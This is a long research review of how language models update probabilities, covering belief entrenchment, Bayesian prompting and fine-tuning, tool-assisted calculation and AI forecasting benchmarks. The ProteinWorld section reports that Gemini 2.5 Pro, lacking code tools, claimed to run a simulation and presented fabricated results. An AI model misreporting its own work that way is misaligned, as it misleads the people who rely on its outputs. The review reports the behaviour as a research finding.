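He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test for language models, fitting a straight line to the changes:

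change in probability = M × starting probability + constant

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, is the covariance between the change in probability and the starting probability, divided by the variance of the starting probability. If the average change is zero at every starting probability, M is zero. Suppose instead that a model starts at 80% on one group of questions and 20% on another, and finishes at averages of 83% and 17%. The average changes, +3 and −3 points, differ by 6 points, and the starting probabilities differ by 60, so M is 6/60, or 0.1. He et al. call a positive slope "belief entrenchment" because the model moves further in the direction it already favored.

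The study tested six models released in 2024 and early 2025 on three kinds of question. The models forecast real events, predicted from the abstract and reviews whether a conference would accept a paper, and judged opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. The models had to reason step by step, and GPT-4o then read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. The table shows the slopes when the models had no further instructions.

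| Model | Forecasting | Paper review | ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.103 | 0.116 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.089 | 0.142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.082 | 0.104 |

All of these slopes except GPT-4o's on forecasting are significantly above zero. He and colleagues also ran the test with an instruction to think critically, and again with an instruction to argue only for the existing belief. Across all three conditions, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The slopes averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView.

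The slopes describe a single step of reasoning, so the drift can add up over several steps. With the average slope for ChangeMyView, two probabilities that start at 80% and 30% move about 5 points further apart with each step.

DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models with built-in reasoning, was significantly less entrenched than the others in the paper's overall comparison. Training a model to reason may therefore reduce the drift, but this is only one model, and He and colleagues did not study such training systematically.

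Debate between two copies of a model had mixed effects. On forecasting questions, none of the slopes from debates differed significantly from zero. In paper review, 13 of the 18 slopes from debates were higher than the corresponding slopes without debate.

### What else could produce a positive slope?

A model can have a positive slope without unduly favoring its initial answers, if those answers were too close to 50%. Suppose that events it initially puts at 70% happen 75% of the time, and those it puts at 30% happen 25% of the time. If reasoning moves its answers to 75% and 25%, it becomes perfectly calibrated and its Brier score improves from 0.190 to 0.1875. But the changes (+5 and −5 points) differ by 10 points and the initial answers differ by 40, so the slope is 0.25, higher than any in the table.

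Some evidence supports this explanation. On questions whose outcomes He and colleagues knew, reasoning moved the probabilities slightly closer to the outcome on average. But on forecasting questions, the combinations of model and instruction with steeper slopes had worse Brier scores. With a slope near zero, the score was slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time, and with a slope of 0.04 it was worse. If the drift only corrected cautious first impressions, steeper slopes should have gone with better forecasts. He and colleagues conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy, but the correlation can't show which causes which, or whether something else causes both.

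Random error in the starting probability pushes the slope in the opposite direction. If GPT-4o reads a belief as 75% when it is really 70%, the next reading will probably be lower. High readings therefore tend to fall and low ones to rise. For a perfect Bayesian, independent errors of this kind would give a slope of

M = −(variance of the error) / (variance of the recorded starting probabilities)

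If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points for the true starting probabilities and 5 for the errors, the slope is −25/425, or about −0.06. Noise of that size could hide real entrenchment, so GPT-4o's slope of almost zero on forecasting questions doesn't show that it updated correctly. The readings do contain some error, since GPT-4o's had correlations of only 0.72 to 0.88 with those of other models and two people. However, an error that stays the same from one step to the next cancels out of the change, so noise may have had little effect.

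GPT-4o's readings of the beliefs could also have raised the slopes. It received all of a model's reasoning at once and was told to judge each step only from that step and the ones before it. If the conclusion still influenced its reading of the beginning, it would record starting beliefs as slightly too high before a rise and slightly too low before a fall, which would create a positive slope even for a perfect Bayesian. GPT-4o was also told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so some readings may reflect its beliefs about the question and not the tested model's.

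The three negative slopes are another reason for doubt. All three come from paper review when models were told to argue only for the existing belief, which is where entrenchment should have been strongest. On forecasting questions, the same instruction raised the slope for five of the six models, which is closer to what was expected.

The models received no new evidence while they reasoned, so an ideal Bayesian, which needs no time to think, wouldn't have changed its probabilities. The slope therefore measures how a model's answers change during reasoning, and we need outcomes to tell whether they improve. For example, if a model moves from 70% to 80% on a set of events, the reasoning made it overconfident if 70% of them happen and corrected it if 80% do.

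### Telling a model to use Bayes' rule

Forecasting questions allow such a comparison because their outcomes eventually become known. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, June 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 questions about events in December 2024. It used four 2024 models without a reasoning mode: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The training data of all four ended before the outcomes were known. The control prompt asked only for a probability.

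One prompt had the models start with a prior based on history or general knowledge, then use the principle behind Bayes' rule to produce a new posterior for each piece of specific information. It raised the average Brier score by 0.030, a highly significant worsening. This is a large increase for these questions, since the four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227 across all prompts, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

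Two prompts about base rates did better, lowering the Brier score by 0.011 and 0.014. The first asked for the historical frequency of similar events and told the model to adjust it to the case. The second asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. Both gains were significant in a simple analysis but not in the main one, which allowed for differences between questions and models. A plain instruction to reason step by step lowered the score by 0.011, which was also not significant in the main analysis.

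The Bayesian prompt also produced the boldest forecasts, on average 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. Boldness isn't necessarily bad, and rewriting the Brier score shows when it pays:

Brier score = 0.25 + average of (p − 0.5)² − 2 × average of (p − 0.5)(o − 0.5)

Here p is the forecast and o is the outcome, 1 or 0. The middle term is the penalty for moving away from 50%, and the last term is a reward for moving in the right direction. The table shows estimates of how each prompt changed the penalty and the reward, based on the published averages and standard deviations. The changes in the Brier score come from the simpler analysis, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

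| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Added cost | Added reward | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | 0.027 | 0.002 | +0.025 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 points | 0.017 | 0.033 | −0.016 |
| Historical frequency first | 15.9 points | 0.012 | 0.028 | −0.016 |
| Out of 100 similar cases | 15.2 points | 0.010 | 0.029 | −0.019 |

The other three prompts also made the forecasts more extreme, but mostly in the right direction. The Bayesian prompt made them the most extreme and added almost no information about what would happen.

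Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated Bayesian updating without being able to reason with probabilities. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for GPT-4o, which solved Li and Rui's fully stated problems almost perfectly. Bad inputs are a more likely cause. The Bayesian and historical-frequency prompts both told the models to start from a base rate and adjust it. The main difference is that the Bayesian prompt required a separate update for every piece of information, and the model had to invent how strong each piece was.

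One of the 100 questions was whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. Suppose a model starts at 5%, lists falling revenue, heavy debt and staff cuts, and doubles the odds for each, ending at 30%. The multiplication is correct, but the forecast could still be much too high if all three are signs of the same financial trouble. Together they may then justify doubling the odds only once, which gives 9.5%. If the model already accounted for that trouble when it chose 5%, it shouldn't update at all.

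The choice of questions probably made the damage worse. Some were about whether a number such as a temperature or an interest rate would be higher a week later. A model without current data has little evidence about these, so a long series of updates is likely to produce unjustified confidence.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, which reason before answering. They did not retest the Bayesian prompt, but another prompt based on conditional probabilities, written by experienced forecasters for an earlier study, also worsened forecasts, raising the Brier score by 0.023. With this prompt, the model had to think of two or three related statements, estimate the probability of the event if each were true, and then settle on a final probability. It did not have to estimate how likely the statements were, or the probability of the event if they were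 false, although the law of total probability requires both.

### Correct arithmetic on uncertain inputs

These results are compatible because the tasks require different things. On the log-odds scale, an update is a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of log likelihood ratios

Step-by-step reasoning helps a model add up terms correctly. That is enough in the protein game, where the prompt supplies every term. In a forecast, the model has to estimate the terms itself, and each additional estimate is another chance to exaggerate the evidence or count it twice. A quick guess at the total may contain fewer of these errors.

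In 20 Questions, the models also had to supply the likelihoods themselves, yet they assigned the true animal a higher probability when they reasoned step by step. This is probably because they had learned facts about animals such as ducks and otters in training and only needed to recall and combine them. Reasoning can thus improve a judgment when the model already has the relevant facts. This might also explain why step-by-step reasoning helps only a little in forecasting, where it can't supply missing facts such as next week's interest rate.

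The results are also hard to compare because they come from different models. The near-perfect results in the protein game come from 2026 models with a reasoning mode, while the harm from the Bayesian prompt was found in 2024 models without one. A newer model might detect that its three pieces of evidence about X overlap.

One experiment could separate errors in a model's prior and likelihood ratios from errors in combining them. A current model would answer the same forecasting questions twice, once directly and once by listing a prior and likelihood ratios and combining them. Software would also combine those figures exactly. If the model's combined answers matched the software's but both did worse than the direct answers, the figures would be at fault. Chen and colleagues reported a similar finding in May 2026. Exact calculation from models' own probabilities often gave worse results than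 the models' heuristic updates.

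## Can training or software tools correct the updates?

Training and software tools can both correct the calculation, but neither guarantees the right prior or likelihoods. Three small models from 2024 became roughly twice as accurate at inferring a user's preferences after training on a Bayesian program's guesses. In October 2026 tests on a problem with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct posterior once it could run code.

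### Teaching a model to guess like a Bayesian

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models act as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user never states a preference, so the model has to infer it from the choices.

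Each user gives each of four features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and chooses the flight with the highest weighted total. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 types of user. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every type that would have chosen a different flight and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 100%. This is Bayes' rule with likelihoods of 0 and 1. The program then recommends the flight with the highest total under the average weights of the remaining types.

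After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant improved from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 45% to 58%. People who played the assistant for a sample of the users went from 39% to 47%.

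Neither step-by-step reasoning nor 30 rounds of evidence helped Gemma 2 9B. Poor updating was only part of the problem, since the model evidently also had trouble turning known preferences into a choice. Even when the prompt contained the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, it recommended the right flight only 38% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each type of user. In one version, called oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommends the flight the user wants. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, it recommends the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which is often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds. The models trained only on flights, so the hotel and shopping results measure transfer. For flights and hotels, the last column gives the Bayesian Assistant's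 accuracy. For shopping, it gives the accuracy of the same model trained directly on shopping.

| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
| Flights, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% | 81% |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% | 81% |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
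| Hotels, Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Web shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Web shopping, Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Web shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task. The shopping task differs more, because it uses descriptions of real products and users who want things like a machine-washable shirt. Its possible preferences are hard to list in full, so an exact Bayesian program is impractical. Bayesian teaching on flights still produced about half to two-thirds of the improvement that came from training on shopping itself.

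All three tasks involve inferring what someone likes from their choices, so the results don't show whether the same training would help a model interpret a medical test or a news report. The trained models were also small and had no reasoning mode, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger or reasoning models would benefit.

### Why guesses can teach more than answers

A teacher that is often wrong works better than one that is always right, probably because the right answer depends on information that isn't yet available to the model.

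Suppose a user's first choice was both the cheapest and the shortest flight, and the next choice is between a cheap, long flight and an expensive, short one. Say 60% of users with this history would take the cheap flight and 40% the short one. The Bayesian Assistant recommends the cheap flight every time. The oracle recommends the flight that each user wants, so the same history leads to different answers in the training data. In a set of three such examples, there is a 35% chance that most of the oracle's answers favor the short flight, even though it is the less likely choice.

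With unlimited data, the oracle's answers would settle at 60 to 40, and a model trained to predict them would learn the right probabilities. The only advantage of training on Bayesian guesses would then be faster learning. Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement from adding more examples, which is some evidence that speed isn't the whole explanation. However, they don't specify whether they checked this for both kinds of teaching.

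They did rule out two other explanations for why Gemma 2 9B learned more from the Bayesian Assistant than from the oracle's correct answers. One is that occasional wrong answers keep a model from memorizing its training data. When they replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45% accuracy. The other is that the Bayesian Assistant helped only because its prior correctly treated all users as equally likely. Gemma still reached 66% when trained on a Bayesian Assistant whose prior was opposite to Gemma's own, compared with 61% when trained on correct answers.

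In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read a trained model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity. They then used the Bayesian Assistant's formula to turn that estimate into a recommendation. For Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses, this recommendation matched the Bayesian Assistant's 86% of the time, barely more than the 84% for the model's own recommendations. For Gemma trained on correct answers, the probe-based recommendation matched 78% of the time and the model's own matched 69%. The model trained on Bayesian guesses therefore used nearly all the preference information the probe could find, whereas the model trained on correct answers left more of it unused.

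To check whether the models used these estimates, Tsvilodub and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to resemble that of a conversation with, for example, a user who likes cheap flights. They then scored whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77% and the other model scored 52%, with chance at about 50%. Bayesian teaching seems to have improved both the estimates and their use. The remaining errors came mostly from the estimates.

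### Good decisions without good probabilities

A model can also make a good decision while stating a poor probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two by splitting the avoidable cost of a decision into two parts:

avoidable cost = belief loss + optimization residual

The belief loss is the extra expected loss from taking the action that the model's stated probability implies instead of the best action. The optimization residual is the extra expected loss from the model's actual action compared with the implied one. Both calculations use the true probability.

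Suppose that treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 2 and failing to treat a sick one carries a loss of 8, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 20%. If the true probability is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 with treatment and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 without it. If a model's estimate is 15%, acting on that estimate would mean not treating, for a belief loss of 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0. If the model recommends treatment anyway, the residual is −1.0, which offsets the belief loss and makes the avoidable loss zero.

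Sun and colleagues first used this method on leading models, most of which now have successors. The models read a table of past cases and estimated the probability of an outcome in a new one. With at most one feature to consider, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort made no errors that led to losses. With five features, Gemini's and Claude's losses came mostly from inaccurate probability estimates. GPT-5.5 with reasoning off often chose badly even on the easy problems. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, it chose the action that fit that probability only 87% to 90% of the time.

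They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that earn a reward. One version earned its reward for accurate probabilities:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − true probability)²

Another earned reward for decisions that kept costs low. The tasks were the table of past cases, hail forecasts and clinical notes, all built from models with known probabilities. Each decision came with one of nine sets of costs, which put the threshold for acting at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.

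Training on probabilities made the stated probabilities more accurate in all three tasks. Decisions made in a separate chat improved much less. They improved more when the model stated its probability and then decided in the same chat. Training on decisions improved the decisions in all three tasks but barely improved the stated probabilities. It helped much less when the model had to state a probability before deciding. Sun and colleagues found the same overall pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

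The flight experiments contain similar cases. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B only on the Bayesian Assistant's estimates of users' preferences. Recommendations calculated from the model's own stated estimates then rose from 48% to 79% correct, but the recommendations it made itself reached only 55%. The gap was reversed for Qwen 2.5 7B, where Bayesian teaching raised the model's own recommendations to 68% correct, while those calculated from its stated estimates stayed near chance, at 36%.

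Sun and colleagues suggest that training on decisions may teach a model a shortcut that avoids estimating the probability, such as escalating any patient with a fever and a cough when missing an infection would be very harmful. But a fixed rule like this would work poorly when the harm from a mistake changes, and the improvement carried over to thresholds that the model hadn't trained on. To choose correctly at all nine thresholds, a model in effect needs an estimate of the probability that is accurate to within about ten percentage points. The model may use a better estimate when it decides than the one it gives when asked.

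Under either explanation, a record of good decisions doesn't make a model's stated probabilities trustworthy. A doctor who wants to apply a different patient's priorities, or combine the model's estimate with another test, needs the probability itself. Rewarding both accurate probabilities and good decisions seems safer. When Sun and colleagues split the training examples evenly between the two, both improved, whether or not the model answered in a single chat.

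### Letting software do the calculation

Another remedy is to let software do the arithmetic. The simple version of ProteinWorld, the protein-guessing game by Filbry and colleagues, has an exact formula. In the hard version, a protein's hidden attributes depend on one another, and each experiment gives only a noisy reading of several at once. The likelihood of a result is then an average over every combination of attributes that the protein might have:

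P(result | protein) = average of P(result | attributes) over the protein's possible attributes

This average has no exact formula, but a program can estimate it with a Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws attributes at random from the protein's distribution, calculates the probability of the result for each draw, and averages these probabilities. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers for four fictional proteins after two experiments.

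| Protein | Reference posterior | No tools | No tools, told not to simulate | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It then described running one, although it couldn't, and reported made-up results. When the prompt forbade simulation, it replaced distributions with their averages and gave zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. If a model uses that zero as its next prior, no later evidence can raise it.

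When it could run Python, the model wrote a program that drew a million samples per protein, and all its probabilities were within 1.5 percentage points of the reference. Across the full set of games, it identified proteins as well as the Bayesian agent did. Gemma 4 31B, also without tools, recognized that it couldn't run code and approximated the answer, so not every reasoning model invents output when it can't run code.

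Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the whole program, whereas earlier systems gave the model a smaller role. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou et al., 2024) asked models for relevant factors and rough probabilities, then used a Bayesian network, which combines linked probabilities, to produce an estimate. The paper reports that these estimates were 30% better than those the models gave directly.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a system for 20 Questions and similar tasks. The model suggests possible answers, such as animals, and the system drops any that conflict with the replies so far. It treats the remaining candidates as equally likely, whatever the model thinks of them. The model also proposes questions and estimates how likely a "yes" would be for each candidate. Software then calculates how much each question should reveal:

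expected information = uncertainty about the reply − average uncertainty about the reply if the answer were known

If the answer is clearly "yes" for half the candidates and "no" for the rest, the question is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the candidates are celebrities and the question is whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, the model may be unable to predict the answer for any of them. The reply is then just as uncertain, but identifying the celebrity would not reduce that uncertainty, so the question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Systems that calculate only the first term, the uncertainty of the reply, would rate the two questions equally.

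With this system, GPT-4o identified 93% of the animals, compared with 45% when it simply chose its own questions and 62% when it reasoned before each one. Across six models from 2024 and three kinds of target, the system raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points.

Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison with three open reasoning models from 2026 (Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 35B). They rebuilt BED-LLM and tested it against a single prompt instructing the model to list up to ten animals, propose up to ten questions, calculate the expected information from each and ask the best one. The prompt worked about as well as the full system, and better at some stages of the game. They conclude that such external systems may no longer be necessary.

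That is good evidence that newer models can carry out the procedure themselves when the prompt spells it out step by step, but it doesn't show that the procedure is unnecessary. The comparison also covered only animals, which are easy for BED-LLM. A harder category, such as everyday things, would leave more room for a difference, since GPT-4o with BED-LLM identified only 64% of them. As in the four-button game, a model can also win without accurate probabilities. An external system keeps an explicit record of the probabilities, which Filbry and colleagues still recommend so that people can inspect it and separate chats stay consistent.

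### A correct calculation needs correct inputs

The ProteinWorld prompt includes the prior and likelihoods, but real questions rarely do, and running code can't correct the values a model supplies itself. If a model incorrectly recalls the screening test's false-positive rate as 5% instead of 9.6%, its code will return 13.9% every time, when the correct answer is 7.8%.

Exact calculation can make results worse when the beliefs it uses are bad. Choudhury and colleagues ran BED-LLM without the step that removes impossible candidates, so the software chose questions based on GPT-4o's raw beliefs. Those beliefs tended to put too much probability on a few candidates and to include some that the replies had already ruled out. GPT-4o then identified 25% of the animals, compared with 45% with no calculation. Treating the remaining candidates as equally likely avoids the overconfidence, but that is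 also an assumption, and someone playing 20 Questions is surely more likely to be thinking of a dog than an aardvark.

Choosing a likelihood can also involve guessing how the world works. In the tables that Sun and colleagues used, the outcome depended on how many features a case had, not which ones, but the prompt didn't mention this. When they scored the models against a rule based on the specific features, the belief losses were smaller. Some of the apparent error may therefore have come from the models interpreting the data in a different but reasonable way.

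Tests with real people showed that the Bayesian Assistant's likelihoods and prior were both wrong. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights, and only about 60% of the choices matched the stated preferences. The Bayesian Assistant's likelihoods give inconsistent choices zero probability, so a single one permanently rules out the person's true preferences. Its prior was wrong because it treated a preference for expensive flights as being as likely as a preference for cheap ones. According to van Steenkiste and Linzen's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026), untrained models often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option, which is a good guess about real travelers, though not about randomly generated users. Untrained Gemma 2 9B was right about 60% of the time on simulated users whose preferences came from real people, compared with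 37% on the full set of simulated users.

Language models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses predicted the human users' choices better than the Bayesian Assistant itself did. As in the study by Chen and colleagues, exact updating on wrong assumptions performed worse than a less exact method. The Bayesian Assistant would be easy to repair. If it gave the flight that fits a person's preferences a likelihood of 80% and the other two 10% each, a choice that went against those preferences would divide the odds of the true preferences by at most 8, and a later choice could restore those odds. But the 80% would have to come from data on how consistently people choose.

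## Do the errors appear when models forecast real events?

Some of the errors do appear, at least in small and older models, which overestimated how likely events were and sometimes forecast less accurately after reading the news. The best AI systems of 2026 forecast about as accurately as expert human forecasters, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they weigh priors and evidence correctly. Few tests have examined how the newest systems revise a forecast.

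### What an outcome can reveal

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define the forecast of an event as

P(event happens | information available before the forecast date)

A forecast of 70% is a posterior, but the forecaster has to supply the prior and the likelihoods. Whether or not the event happens, the outcome doesn't show that 70% was the right answer. Errors in the prior and the evidence can also cancel out, as they can in the screening problem.

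Even measuring accuracy takes many outcomes. Suppose the events that a model puts at 70% happen 60% of the time. Its Brier score on those events is worse by an average of only (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01, than if it had answered 60%. Because chance affects each outcome, a tester would need nearly 400 independent questions for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors.

The outcome of a past event may also have leaked into the model's training data or search results, so the safest tests use events that haven't happened yet.

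### Parity with expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known test of this kind. As Epoch AI explains, it compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people who have exceptional forecasting records. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus ("market" questions), and the rest from databases of things like share prices ("dataset" questions).

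*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly did worse than the base rate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

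The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results neither rule out nor prove equal accuracy. The institute says they fit parity better than an AI lead. It warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

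Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of an old baseline, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of 10 expert "Pro" forecasters with a team of the 10 best bots on 99 questions. It hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six seasons. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

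| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons, but in neither of the 2026 seasons. The Pros did better when everyone competed individually. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

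### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) disputes the institute's claim. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. (Interests run the other way too. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew earlier doubts about AI forecasters while working with the AI forecasting company Preseen.)

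Good Judgment first objects that the human baseline is out of date and unrepresentative. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, working largely alone and updating little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. The 2026 Metaculus results address part of this objection because they show near-parity between models and people forecasting at the same time. Good Judgment wrote before Metaculus published those results, and cited earlier seasons that the Pros had won by a large margin.

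It also objects that many market questions hardly need judgment, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked a related concern, that the people and the AI systems faced questions of different difficulty. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, in their favor. But Dominus measured difficulty by how uncertain the market was, so the correction doesn't show how AI systems would do on the unusual political and business questions that Good Judgment's clients ask.

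The third objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench includes a recent price in the prompt for market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system that relied heavily on market data did only as well as the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters did better, giving a September 2025 rate cut a probability of 100% when the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one outcome can't show that 100% was better justified than the market's estimate.

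Dominus replies that the superforecasters saw the prices as well. One of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying also isn't enough to reach the top of the table. ForecastBench converts an adjusted Brier score into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. In August 2026, Dominus estimated that repeating the price in the prompt would score 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi.

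Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they saw, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The figure of 442 is probably too high, because the calculation uses the price on the day the forecast was due, which was ten days later and more accurate than the price in the prompt. On the published leaderboard, 75% of entries scored no better than the estimated score for copying the older price.

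### A market price as a prior

A forecaster who knows nothing the market doesn't should give the market price, so copying the price isn't a mistake in itself. The price is in effect a good prior, and the question is whether a model improves on it.

ForecastBench has run its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, the typical index was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, which correspond to Brier scores of about 0.235 and 0.102. Repeating the price would have scored about 0.085. A forecaster who correctly combined the price with other information could not do worse than the price on average, so the changes these models made to the price reduced accuracy overall. They gave too little weight to the prior or too much to their own evidence. The figures pool 30 runs, so they don't show how individual models behaved.

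### Revising a forecast after news

Small models can overreact badly to news. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) mainly studies fake articles, but it also tests models on genuine ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, forecast 500 questions, of which 15% resolved "yes". Its average forecast rose from 33% without articles to 49% with them. Its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, while answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127.

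News should raise some forecasts and lower others, so across many questions a Bayesian's average forecast should stay about the same unless it was wrong to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B's average was already too high, and the news articles raised it further. The articles slightly helped the model distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, so the main problem was that almost any relevant article raised its forecast probability of "yes".

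Two changes reduced the error. Taking the median of separate forecasts, one from each article and one made with no article, lowered the Brier score to 0.222. A prompt that stressed base rates, combined with a stricter limit on articles, lowered the average forecast to 39% and the Brier score to 0.184.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, conclude instead that models respond too little. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 1,613 questions, each paired with a news item, and compared the changes in the models' forecasts with changes in the Metaculus community's forecasts. But when the models stated their confidence, they matched the direction of the community's change (up, down or unchanged) in only 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing would match about a third of the time.

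It is hard to say that the moves were too small when so many went in the wrong direction, and the study's error measure doesn't separate wrong direction from wrong size. The measure also rescales the community's probabilities so that a move from 50% to 100% counts as only 23 points. The models did better, at up to 49%, when the prompt asked only for the direction of the change.

Newer models usually update in the right direction on simpler material. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday scenes, each paired with a sentence that made a hypothesis more or less likely. The models' probabilities moved the right way by an average of 16 to 29 points. In 13 of the 15 setups, they moved less when the prompt attributed the sentence to "someone", which is reasonable because the speaker might be wrong. Jhang doesn't judge whether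 the moves were the right size, since nobody knows the correct probabilities.

For real forecasts by recent models, the best evidence is indirect. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models, mostly from late 2025, forecast 150 Kalshi questions at five points between the opening and closing of the market. The models could search the web but not see the prices. The study scores them against the market:

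skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

Claude Opus 4.5's skill score relative to the market fell from +0.17 just after the market opened to −0.83 just before it closed. Claude may still have learned from the news during that time, because the score is based on a ratio that exaggerates small gaps once the market is nearly certain. For example, if the market's Brier score fell from 0.20 to 0.02, those skill scores would mean that Claude's Brier score fell from 0.167 to 0.037. Claude's forecasts would have improved a great deal, though less than the market's.

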